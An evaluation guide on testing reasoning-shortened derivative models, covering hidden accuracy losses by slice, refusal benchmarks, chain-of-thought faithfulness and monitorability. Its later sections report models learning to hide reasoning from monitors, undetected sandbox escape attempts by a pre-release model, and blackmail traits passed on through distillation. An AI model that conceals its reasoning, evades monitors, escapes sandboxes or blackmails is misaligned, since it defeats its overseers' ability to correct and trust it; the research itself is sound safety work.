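A derivative can pass a well-designed test of average accuracy and still be much worse than its base model at one kind of task. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) gives an extreme example of how an average can mislead. It describes two versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on long chains of thought that another model had shortened by rewriting, and the other on the same chains cut off at the same length. The version trained on cut-off chains scored higher overall, 83.0% against 81.7%, but much lower in mathematics, 61.5% against 89.5%. It still came out ahead because it was slightly better at medicine, and the test had more than three times as many medical questions as mathematical ones.

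### How an average hides a loss

Many benchmarks consist mostly of easy questions. Suppose a test has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The base model solves 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, while the derivative solves 98% and 45%. Overall accuracy falls from 94.2% to 92.7%, which is within a 2-point margin, even though the derivative solves a quarter fewer hard questions than the base model.

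Response length matters most on questions near the limit of a model's ability, and a benchmark on which the base model is nearly perfect has few of them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled many answers to each question from three Qwen3 models and sorted the questions by how often the model solved them. Accuracy barely depended on length on questions that the model solved more than three quarters of the time, or on those it solved less than a quarter of the time, where extra tokens rarely led to a correct answer. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct response and fell when responses were much shorter or much longer. A model tuned to think less could therefore do badly on that middle group and show almost no loss on school mathematics.

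In an average, gains on one benchmark can also cancel losses on another. Qwick's main results table shows an average gain of 1.5 points across six benchmarks. Most of that comes from a 7.3-point rise on LiveCodeBench, which the token cap may partly explain. A 6.25-point loss on the competition-mathematics benchmark HMMT is reported below the table, in a list of limitations. Including HMMT as a seventh benchmark cuts the average gain to 0.4 points.

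### Splitting the results

A tester can look for hidden losses by splitting the same results by difficulty, by subject, by the length of the base model's chain of thought, and by whether the questions resemble the training data.

Some benchmarks come with difficulty labels. MATH-500, for example, sorts its problems into five levels. Where there are no labels, the tester can run the base model several times on each question and use its success rate as the measure of difficulty. The base model's score must come from separate runs, because some of its right answers are lucky and some of its wrong ones unlucky. On MMMU, for example, Qwick missed about 11% of the questions that the base model got right and solved about 35% of those that it got wrong. Labelling the first group "easy" and the second "hard" would make Qwick look worse at easy questions and much better at hard ones, but a second run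 of the base model would show the same pattern.

Generated puzzles allow finer control because the tester chooses what makes them hard. Kaiser and colleagues separately varied the number of steps, the complexity of each step, and the share of statements that mattered to the answer. Efficiency fell steeply between trivial and slightly complex steps, then levelled off. It was often best when a moderate share of the statements mattered. A model tuned to think less might do as well as before on long puzzles but worse on those with many irrelevant statements, and a single "hard" category would not reveal this.

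Testers can split results by subject using only the labels that most large benchmarks already have. They should publish the results for every subject, because the worst subject will look bad partly by chance.

A tuned model has the most reasoning to lose on the questions where the base model's chain of thought is longest, so accuracy and truncation rate are worth reporting separately for the longest fifth. A tester can also measure how much of that reasoning the base model needed. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut correct chains of thought after each step, forced the model to answer, and found the earliest cut that gave the right answer. On the easiest level of MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could do without the last 73% of its steps on average. On the hardest level, that share fell to 46%. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, it fell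 from 71.5% to 58.9%. Cutting 60% of the steps everywhere would therefore remove little that the smaller model needed on easy problems but a good deal that it needed on hard ones. The test counts lucky early guesses as correct answers, so the true shares are probably lower.

The last split is between in-domain and out-of-domain benchmarks, on which ThinkingCap's accuracy moved in opposite directions.

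### Qwick's two disclosed losses

Horiuchi reports that on HMMT the base model got 187 of 240 answers right (77.9%) and Qwick got 172 (71.7%), with 32% fewer tokens. An unpaired test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so a developer running a routine significance check would report no significant difference.

The unpaired test makes two errors with opposite effects. It ignores that both models attempted the same problems, which makes the evidence for a loss look weaker than it is. It also treats the 240 answers as separate problems, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the answers come from four seeds and are presumably four attempts at each of 60 problems. The rule of thumb for paired differences, p × (1 − p), allows a rough correction. The p-value would be about 0.02 if four attempts at one problem were as informative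 as attempts at four different problems, and about 0.24 if the extra attempts added nothing. The true value lies somewhere between. Horiuchi could settle this by counting how many of the four attempts each model got right on each problem, then resampling whole problems in a bootstrap.

Even without that analysis, the result is not evidence that Qwick kept its ability. The unpaired 95% interval runs from a 14-point loss to a 1.5-point gain, so Qwick would fail a non-inferiority test with any sensible margin. ThinkingCap also lost 3.3 points on HMMT, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for both losses. Horiuchi counts "budget-correct" answers, presumably those finished within the token cap. Since a cap usually penalises the model that writes more, the loss might be larger with a higher cap.

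The other disclosed loss is in engineering, one of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. The base model got 753 of 969 questions right and Qwick got 733, a drop of 2.1 points. Qwick got 32 fewer right across all 12,032 questions, and engineering accounts for 20 of that 32, though it has only 8% of the questions. Qwick lost 0.1 points across the other 13 subjects combined.

The engineering loss is weak evidence that Qwick is worse than its base model in that subject. Taken alone, the loss has a p-value of about 0.12 in a paired test. If Qwick were exactly as accurate as its base model in all 14 subjects, there would still be about a 60% chance of at least one subject showing a loss at least this significant. Several other subjects have only a few hundred questions, so their scores vary more from run to run.

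The engineering loss may still be real. Many engineering questions in MMLU-Pro need several steps of calculation, as HMMT problems do, so the losses on both could have the same cause. The easiest check is to rerun both models on the 969 engineering questions with new seeds. A loss caused by sampling luck would mostly vanish, while a real one would stay near two points.

### Where shorter reasoning has cost accuracy

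Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, were among the first to train a reasoning model to write less, and their results varied with the difficulty of the problem. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A correct answer earned less reward the longer it was relative to the model's other correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer earned nothing, so even a long correct answer earned more than a short wrong one. For comparison, they trained the model directly on its own shortest correct answers.

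| Benchmark | Base model | Reward that favours short correct answers | Training on shortest correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 88.9%, 85% fewer tokens | 87.9%, 73% fewer tokens |
| MATH500 | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 88.3%, 51% fewer tokens | 78.2%, 65% fewer tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens | 53.3%, 30% fewer tokens | 20.0%, 57% fewer tokens |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, training with the reward saved 55% of the tokens and kept about 95% of the accuracy. The saving shrank as the problems got harder, as a user would want. The model trained on the shortest answers scored one point below the reward-trained model on GSM8K and 33 points below it on AIME. A developer who tested only on GSM8K's school mathematics would have seen little reason to prefer one method over the other.

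The paper also shows how a summary can mix results from different settings. Its introduction lists savings of about 50% on GSM8K, 30% on MATH and 16% on AIME, with a slight gain in accuracy on AIME. In the full results, the setting that gave the 50% and 30% savings lowered accuracy on AIME by 4.4 points. The gain seems to come from a milder setting. AIME has only 30 problems, each attempted ten times, so neither the gain nor the loss is reliable.

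Griot and colleagues' study is much larger. Two teacher models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 283,000 correct chains of thought. Two other models then shortened them to 9% to 21% of their original length. In 48 runs, the researchers trained four student models on the full chains, the shortened chains or the answers alone. They compared the students at temperature 0, with a cap of 8,192 tokens. Students trained on full chains had the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method.

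Students trained on short chains kept up to 96% of the accuracy, but the loss varied by subject. The table shows the change in points when students learned from chains that Llama-3.3-70B had shortened instead of the Qwen teacher's full chains.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.1 | −3.3 | −6.0 |
| Science | −3.1 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| Medicine | −6.0 | −4.7 | −6.6 |
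| Common sense | −3.1 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| Out-of-domain reasoning | −3.3 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| Out-of-domain knowledge | −4.6 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| All questions | −5.0 | −3.2 | −4.6 |

Griot and colleagues say that medicine suffers most because medical reasoning is dense with facts such as drug names and doses, so deleting a token does more harm than it would in a wordy derivation. But the two larger students lost at least as much accuracy on everyday reasoning tests from outside the training data as they did on medicine. Testing those students only on held-out questions from the training datasets would have underestimated the damage.

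Errors in the rewritten chains probably explain little of the loss, since a third model compared each chain with its original and judged 98% of them faithful. The students lacked the working that the rewriting had removed. How a developer removes it also matters, as the cut-off chains showed. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found a similar effect in models that operate websites. Students trained on full reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks, compared with 33.6% for those trained on no reasoning and 26.8% for those trained on reasoning cut off after 250 characters.

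Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, varied how heavily they rewrote the reasoning while keeping its length about the same. The lightest version only trimmed words. Heavier ones edited steps, merged them, or replaced the whole argument with a template. Accuracy in mathematics fell with each heavier treatment. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the heavy versions did as well as the light ones or better. Their explanation is that a mathematical derivation depends on exact intermediate values, while a general question usually has many acceptable lines of argument. If they are right, a tuned model that appears to lose no accuracy on multiple-choice science questions could still be worse at calculation.

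The two studies found different token savings in student models. Griot and colleagues' students wrote about as briefly as their training examples. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, students trained on shortened versions of long chains still wrote at length. A tester should count tokens separately in each slice, because the training examples don't reliably predict the saving.

### Removing "wait" and other reflection words

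Reasoning models often mark a check or a change of plan with words such as "wait", "but" or "alternatively". In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made such words almost impossible for a model to generate, without retraining it. Three models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning then wrote 13% to 31% fewer tokens on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and their accuracy changed by between about −2 and +6 percentage points.

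The smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation, lost more accuracy as the problems got harder. On AMC 2023, the easiest of the three sets, the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions lost about as little as the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 the loss passed 5 points, and on AIME 2025 it passed 12, or about four of the set's 30 problems. The researchers attribute this to the training method, arguing that distilled models copy the structure of a chain of thought and reason poorly without its cues. But the distilled models were also smaller, so the experiment can't show whether training method or size caused the larger losses.

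*ReflCtrl* (2025) reports a more reassuring result from a method that shifts the model's internal activity away from reflection without banning words. A distilled 8-billion-parameter model lost only 0.2 points on the hard questions in MATH-500. Both results may be right, because MATH-500's hardest level is easier than AIME 2025.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections leave the model's candidate answer unchanged. To test whether they still help in training, the researchers cut Qwen3-8B's chains of thought after one to six reflections and trained student models on each version, with the same total number of training tokens. Students trained on more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer responses. Deleting every reflection that leaves the answer unchanged from the training data may therefore produce a less accurate student.

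The number of reflection words is still a poor measure of reasoning quality. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher model replace a few of a student's tokens as the student wrote. Steering the replacements towards reflection words lengthened responses from 1,345 tokens to 2,156 and raised accuracy from 28.4% to 34.9%. Replacing tokens at random gave 32.9% accuracy in 1,506 tokens, and the two accuracies did not differ significantly. Bian and colleagues cut reflection words by 79% through training, and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. A tester should therefore measure accuracy on hard questions instead of counting how often a derivative writes "wait".

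### Losses in other languages, in admitting ignorance and in confidence

Some abilities barely affect an English mathematics or science score. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them by comparing models with shortened reasoning to their own base models. MMLU-ProX tests knowledge in 29 languages, and part of FaithEval tests whether a model admits that it can't answer a question from the supplied text.

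| Base model | Shortening method | Multilingual accuracy | Admits that a question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 (trained to meet a length target) | 26.2% → 25.7% | 51.0% → 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | VeriThinker (trained to check answers) | 35.5% → 25.3% | 60.2% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 65.9% → 68.2% | 75.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip (drops less important tokens) | 65.9% → 60.3% | 75.8% → 75.0% |

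The effect of a method on accuracy depends on the base model and the task. L1 lowered the small model's score on unanswerable questions by 16 points but raised the larger model's by 3, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked on one base model will do as well on another. VeriThinker and TokenSkip lost accuracy across languages, while their scores on unanswerable questions hardly changed. Qwick had its largest token saving, 54%, on the Japanese benchmark JMMLU, where its 1.0-point loss could be chance.

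Shortening may also change a model's *calibration*, which is how well its confidence predicts whether it is right. Programs that send doubtful answers to a person depend on this. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models trained by supervised fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning and by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects the student's own attempts. On mathematics, each method made confidence useful at a different point in the reasoning. Models from on-policy distillation judged a question's difficulty best before they began to reason, but later in the chain their more confident answers could be wrong more often. The study didn't test shortening. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did look at length and found no consistent link between changes in length and changes in confidence. The training method is therefore a more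 likely source of trouble than brevity, and two tuned models that reason at the same length may need separate checks.

### When shorter reasoning is more accurate

Thinking less sometimes improves accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* trained families of models that differed only in how strongly the reward penalised length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty solved 19.5% with more than 12,000. Accuracy in programming also rose and then fell as length increased.

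The researchers sampled many answers to each problem to find out why. As responses got longer, the most common answer to each problem was right more often, but individual answers also differed from it more often. The longer-thinking model was therefore better under majority voting but worse on single answers. A derivative's gain on single answers may not carry over to a system that samples ten and keeps the most common one, so a tester should score both.

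Gains also appear on questions that a model solves only sometimes. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a length penalty, and accuracy improved on problems that the base model had solved in 25% to 50% of attempts. They suggest that longer responses add steps that overturn a correct line of reasoning. Some of that gain may not be real, because scores on questions chosen for a low base score tend to rise on any new run. Fixed difficulty labels avoid this problem. Using them, Bian and colleagues found accuracy gains of 2.9 points on level 3 of MATH-500 and 6.3 points on level 4, and their model still saved about 4,740 tokens per response on level 5. *ConPress* (2026), which tests a different training method, reports smaller percentage cuts in tokens on the harder levels and roughly stable accuracy on all five.

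Longer training with a length penalty can make responses longer again. When He and colleagues continued to train Qwen3-4B with the penalty, responses first got shorter without losing accuracy. Then the average length began to rise, mostly because wrong answers were getting longer. A developer who watches only the average might see a small change and miss that the model increasingly fails to finish its solutions. Average length should therefore always be reported with separate figures for right and wrong answers.

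A token cap can produce a gain that looks just like these. In Griot and colleagues' table, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.1 points higher on mathematics when trained on shortened chains than when trained on full ones. The full-chain version hit the 8,192-token cap on 6% of all questions, and the researchers attribute its mathematics deficit to those responses. The results with their other teacher, gpt-oss-120B, which writes much shorter chains, are consistent with this explanation. When Llama was trained on that teacher's full chains, it hit the cap on only 1.8% of questions and scored 10.3 points higher on mathematics than when trained on the shortened ones.

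A tester can trace the source of a gain by checking how the base model failed on each question that only the derivative got right. If the base model hit the cap, the tester reruns it with a higher one. A right answer then means that the cap caused the gain. If the base model still loops at the higher cap, the derivative has fixed a real fault. If the base model finished with a wrong answer, the tester can force it to answer at several earlier points, as Zhai and colleagues did. Correct answers at several of those points suggest that the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it, and that stopping sooner helped. If the right answer never appeared, the derivative either reasoned better or was right by chance, and the tester needs repeated runs to tell which.

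The tester needs to do the same for the questions the derivative lost. Otherwise, lucky wins count as improvements, and nobody checks whether the losses were also due to chance.

### Choosing slices for an intended use

A developer who knows what the model is for can choose a few slices of the test data in advance and use the rest to look for unexpected accuracy losses.

| Intended use | Slices to compare | Likely hidden loss |
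|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, physics, engineering | Difficulty levels; the longest fifth of the base model's responses; a high token cap | Hard problems that need long calculations |
| Medical or other specialist reference | Each subject separately, including subjects outside the training data | Facts that the shorter reasoning no longer brings up |
| Programming | Problems grouped by how often the base model solves them; two token caps | A gain from finishing in time that hides worse solutions |
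| Answering from supplied documents | Questions that the documents can't answer; documents with much irrelevant text | Confident answers to unanswerable questions |
| Users who write in other languages | Each language that they use | A fall in some languages behind a stable English score |
| Large volumes of simple questions | Easy questions; truncation rate; length of wrong answers | Occasional runaway responses |
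| Software that uses confidence or majority votes | Calibration; accuracy of the most common answer | Unreliable confidence, or a smaller gain from voting |

Each slice needs enough questions of its own. By Singh's formula, a slice on which the models disagree on 17% of questions needs about 420 questions to establish a 5-point margin and about 1,200 to establish a 3-point margin. Sixty HMMT problems are too few for either, however many seeds the developer runs, so a tester would have to combine several competitions. When a slice shows a loss, the tester should confirm it on new questions of the same kind before attributing it to the training.

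## Checking safety behaviour and whether the reasoning can still be monitored

Training a model to think less can make it more likely to answer harmful requests, such as how to make a poison. It can also make it harder for someone reading the chain of thought to tell why the model answered as it did. Accuracy tables don't measure either problem, however finely they are broken down, because they only cover questions with right answers.

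Shortening a model's reasoning through training changes the same weights that it relies on to refuse harmful requests, so refusal can weaken even if the new training data contains nothing about harm. Zeng and colleagues, who tested models with shortened reasoning in 29 languages, suggest that a model may also refuse less because its shorter chain of thought leaves out the part where it considers whether a request is harmful. They tested neither explanation.

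### ThinkingCap's refusal test

BottleCap AI tested ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B and its base model on two sets of 300 prompts. One set is a sample from the safety part of an NVIDIA training dataset, and the other is HEx-PHI, a list of harmful instructions. Some of the prompts are jailbreaks, worded to get round a model's refusals. Each model answered every prompt with five different seeds, and a language model marked a reply safe if it refused the request or deflected it harmlessly.

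| | Nemotron-Safety | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, base model | 98.9% ± 0.8 | 99.9% ± 0.2 |
| Safe replies, ThinkingCap | 99.0% ± 0.4 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
| Reasoning tokens, base model | 1,242 | 693 |
| Reasoning tokens, ThinkingCap | 933 | 543 |
| Per-question saving | 23.8% | 20.0% |

BottleCap AI concludes that its training "leaves safety behaviour intact" because the two models are statistically indistinguishable. As with accuracy, that is evidence only if the test could have shown a loss. On Nemotron-Safety, about 17 of the base model's 1,500 replies were unsafe, against about 15 of ThinkingCap's. On HEx-PHI, the base model gave one or two unsafe replies and ThinkingCap gave none. These results rule out a collapse of refusals on similar requests. But a derivative could become much less cautious before it gave an unsafe reply to a prompt that the base model always refuses, just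 as it could become less accurate before it missed a question that the base model always gets right. Even 300 refusals out of 300 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on similar prompts.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both scored 100% when a long text contained the harmful request outright, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. A perfect score on explicit requests therefore may not carry over to requests the model has to infer.

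BottleCap AI also warns that neither dataset has a held-out part and that, with scores this high, it can't rule out that Qwen's developers trained the base model on these prompts. If they did, the refusals would be weak evidence of how the model handles prompts with new wording.

The average saving on the two sets is also slightly less than half of ThinkingCap's 45.8% average on out-of-domain benchmarks, so the check covers only mild shortening of the reasoning. ThinkingCap may have learned to keep its reasoning about harmful requests, or the base model may have had little unnecessary reasoning there to cut.

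Automatic judges make mistakes too. Llama Guard 3, the judge Zeng and colleagues used, agreed with human annotators on 90% of 513 replies. BottleCap AI's judge flagged about 33 of 6,000 replies, so a person could read all the flagged replies and a sample of the rest.

### Prompts that could reveal a loss

A stronger test starts with prompts on which the base model sometimes fails. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, would suit many small models, since Qwen3-8B replied safely to only 68.8% of them. By Singh's formula, the smallest margin a tester can establish with 400 prompts is about 5.6 points if the models disagree on a fifth of them, so a tester would need to combine several sets. These should include recent jailbreaks, requests scattered across a long document, and tasks from AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with tools will carry out harmful multi-step tasks.

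The tester also needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on both of BottleCap AI's sets. Shorter reasoning could plausibly also lead to refusals of harmless prompts, if the model stops at the first alarming word and never works out what the user meant.

Asking questions that a supplied text can't answer tests whether a model hallucinates or admits that it doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues found one of their largest drops on this test, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Thinkless, a method that teaches a model to decide when to reason. The model recognised 36.4% of these questions as unanswerable, compared with 53.2% for its base model, and its reasoning on them was longer (691 tokens compared with 487). The test should also include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that called every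 question unanswerable would get a perfect score.

### Does shorter reasoning weaken refusals?

Zeng and colleagues ran HarmBench on shortened models and their base models at temperature 0. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Base model | Shortening method | Reasoning tokens | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 682 | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 (training to meet a length target) | 553 | 58.8% |
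| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip (dropping less important tokens) | 500 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Be concise" in the prompt | 880 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | none | 1,378 | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | averaging its weights with another model's | 224 | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | training on preferences for short, good answers | 376 | 82.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | none | 1,718 | 64.2% |
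| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 847 | 54.2% |

The L1 derivative of Qwen3-8B gave 40 fewer safe replies out of 400 than the original model, a drop of more than four standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired differences. It improved at multilingual questions and at recognising unanswerable ones, so an average of the three scores would have hidden the loss. Its score for completing AgentHarm's harmful tasks also rose, from 55.5% to 61.7%, but with only 176 tasks the rise could be due to chance.

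The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the pattern. TokenSkip produced the shortest reasoning of the Qwen3-8B versions, yet its score fell far less than L1's. Telling the model to be concise lengthened its reasoning on these prompts and still lowered its score by 5.8 points. The weight-averaged model reasoned in a sixth of the tokens and was, if anything, safer. Zeng and colleagues trained the 82.2% model themselves, on pairs of answers in which the better one was also shorter. The same training method lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.8 points, which could be chance.

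In other studies, limiting a model's reasoning without retraining it often made it safer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) lowered the reasoning limit for three DeepSeek-R1 models from 1,024 tokens to single digits. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded less often as the limit fell, and switching reasoning off was safest. On WildJailbreak, whose attacks are more adaptive, the success rate stayed high until almost no reasoning remained. *SafeChain* (2025) also found that R1 models were safest with no reasoning, but that forcing them to reason for longer than usual helped too. The researchers' explanation is that unsafe thoughts lead to unsafe answers, and that long reflection gives the model a chance to notice those thoughts.

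A 2025 survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, found no consensus on how reasoning length affects safety, and few evaluations of models made to reason concisely. Newer results suggest that retraining a model is more likely to weaken its refusals than shortening its reasoning is. R1 seems to have been safer without a chain of thought, so this may not hold for models that rely heavily on theirs to judge requests.

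### Can a reader still predict the model's answers?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured how training for brevity affects faithfulness. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using three forms of length pressure. One cut off training attempts at a fixed length, one set a target length in the prompt (L1), and one rewarded a correct attempt for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

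They then gave the models seven kinds of decision, such as predicting from a description whether a patient has diabetes. A second model saw one decision and had to predict what the first would decide in a similar case, once without reading its chain of thought and once after reading it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provides:

faithfulness score = (accuracy with the chain − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

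For the untrained Qwen3-8B, reading the chain of thought raised prediction accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is a gain of 9.5 percentage points out of a possible 31.7, which gives a score of about 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions.

| Base model | Length pressure | Chain of thought shortened by | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reward relative to other attempts | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
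| Qwen3-8B | Cut-off during training | 42% | 29.8% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reward relative to other attempts | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B-Think | Target length in the prompt | about 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |

Most of the loss of faithfulness came from inconsistent answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how often the answer matched the model's most common one. Changes in that share correlated strongly with changes in faithfulness (0.87), while changes in length correlated weakly (0.46). Before training, for instance, the Olmo model diagnosed diabetes in every patient with diabetic glucose levels and in 1% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of answers for the first group, about half for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its chain of thought still listed glucose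 as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

Consistency is easy to check on any derived model because the check needs neither a second model nor an answer key. It can fall even when accuracy stays the same.

### Can a monitor still catch a hidden influence?

*Monitorability* is the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, as defined in the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The chain of thought is an important part of that evidence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that models can learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving if training penalises "bad thoughts", so OpenAI put no direct training pressure on either model's chain of thought. A length penalty does put pressure on the chain of thought, but on its length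 rather than its content. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper from several laboratories, warns that such a penalty might teach a model to skip important steps.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with a method from OpenAI researchers. They added material to the prompt that might sway the model, then checked whether a monitor reading only the chain of thought could tell that the material had swayed it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing gets 0. The first test added material that revealed the user's views, and the second added a sentence claiming that most doctors or colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer to a medical question.

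The users' views stayed easy to detect. Even with chains up to 70% shorter, no derivative scored more than 0.08 below its base model, because the model still mentioned the user's leanings early on. Most derivatives also lost 0.1 or less on the 150 medical questions, but L1 with a 512-token target lost more than 0.2 on all three base models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-8B version often stopped mentioning the planted claim. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the claim in 40% of responses that gave the planted answer, against 6% for the base model. The Qwen3-4B version more often mentioned the claim as agreeing with its own conclusion, which gave the monitor no grounds to flag the response.

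The drop correlated with how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the base model (0.68), not with its absolute length. ThinkingCap's savings of 60% to 74% on several science, common-sense and mathematics benchmarks are therefore large enough to justify the same test, although its base model is much bigger and its training may differ. Some derivatives also followed the planted claims more often, which is a separate problem.

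Earlier experiments, summarised by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, gave conflicting results on whether length penalties reduce monitorability. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect, though their models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

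All this evidence comes from fairly small models answering single questions, but monitors matter most for agents. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried a benchmark of agents with hidden goals, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't do its tasks reliably enough to test. Nobody seems to have published a monitorability test of ThinkingCap, Qwick, Caveling or Jackrong's models.

Agents based on the strongest models are already getting harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. Without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier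 model solved problems that would take about 6. In a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what an agent can reach) with the weakest protection, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against under 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only the agent's actions. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version without safeguards.

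AISI measured a trend across models, not the effect of shortening a model's reasoning, but its results still matter for a model tuned to think less. A short chain of thought is weak evidence that a very capable model did little reasoning. A monitor with less reasoning to read also has to rely more on the model's actions, and can miss a good deal as a result.

### What a student picks up from its teacher

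A student model trained on another model's text may pick up other traits besides brevity. Researchers call this *subliminal learning* when the training data seems unrelated to the trait. König, Kazmi and colleagues note in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that the evidence for it has been mostly qualitative.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested whether distillation passes on political censorship. They work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models and so gains if customers believe distillation is safe. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on financial questions, using answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens topics sensitive in China. They then asked 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive topic with a similar one from elsewhere,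 such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

| Model | Sensitive topics | Matched topics | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained on the teacher's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

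These are the 76 pairs on core political topics. The matched topics are the design's strength because they help distinguish a model that avoids one country's history from one that is cautious about everything. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that the experiment covers only one pairing of models, leaves out general safety prompts and doesn't explain why the censorship didn't carry over.

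Independent work found the opposite. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, with reasoning off. Only four of the prompts touched on topics sensitive in China. Even after Conmy removed everything a filter flagged, the student denied about 35% of the documented facts the test asked about, up from 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts on those topics with honest answers from another model cut the denial rate to about 5%.

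In a second experiment, Conmy trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in a well-known test scenario. The NVIDIA model's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data made no difference, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers with another model's cut the rate to 8.7%.

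The breadth of the training data may explain the conflict, since CTGT used only financial questions and Conmy used general ones. The student model matters too, because Conmy's Llama had no chat training and had to learn how to answer from the teacher, whereas gpt-oss was a finished model with an established way of answering. Reasoning derivatives usually start from finished models, but that may not protect them, because the NVIDIA student that picked up blackmail also started from one.

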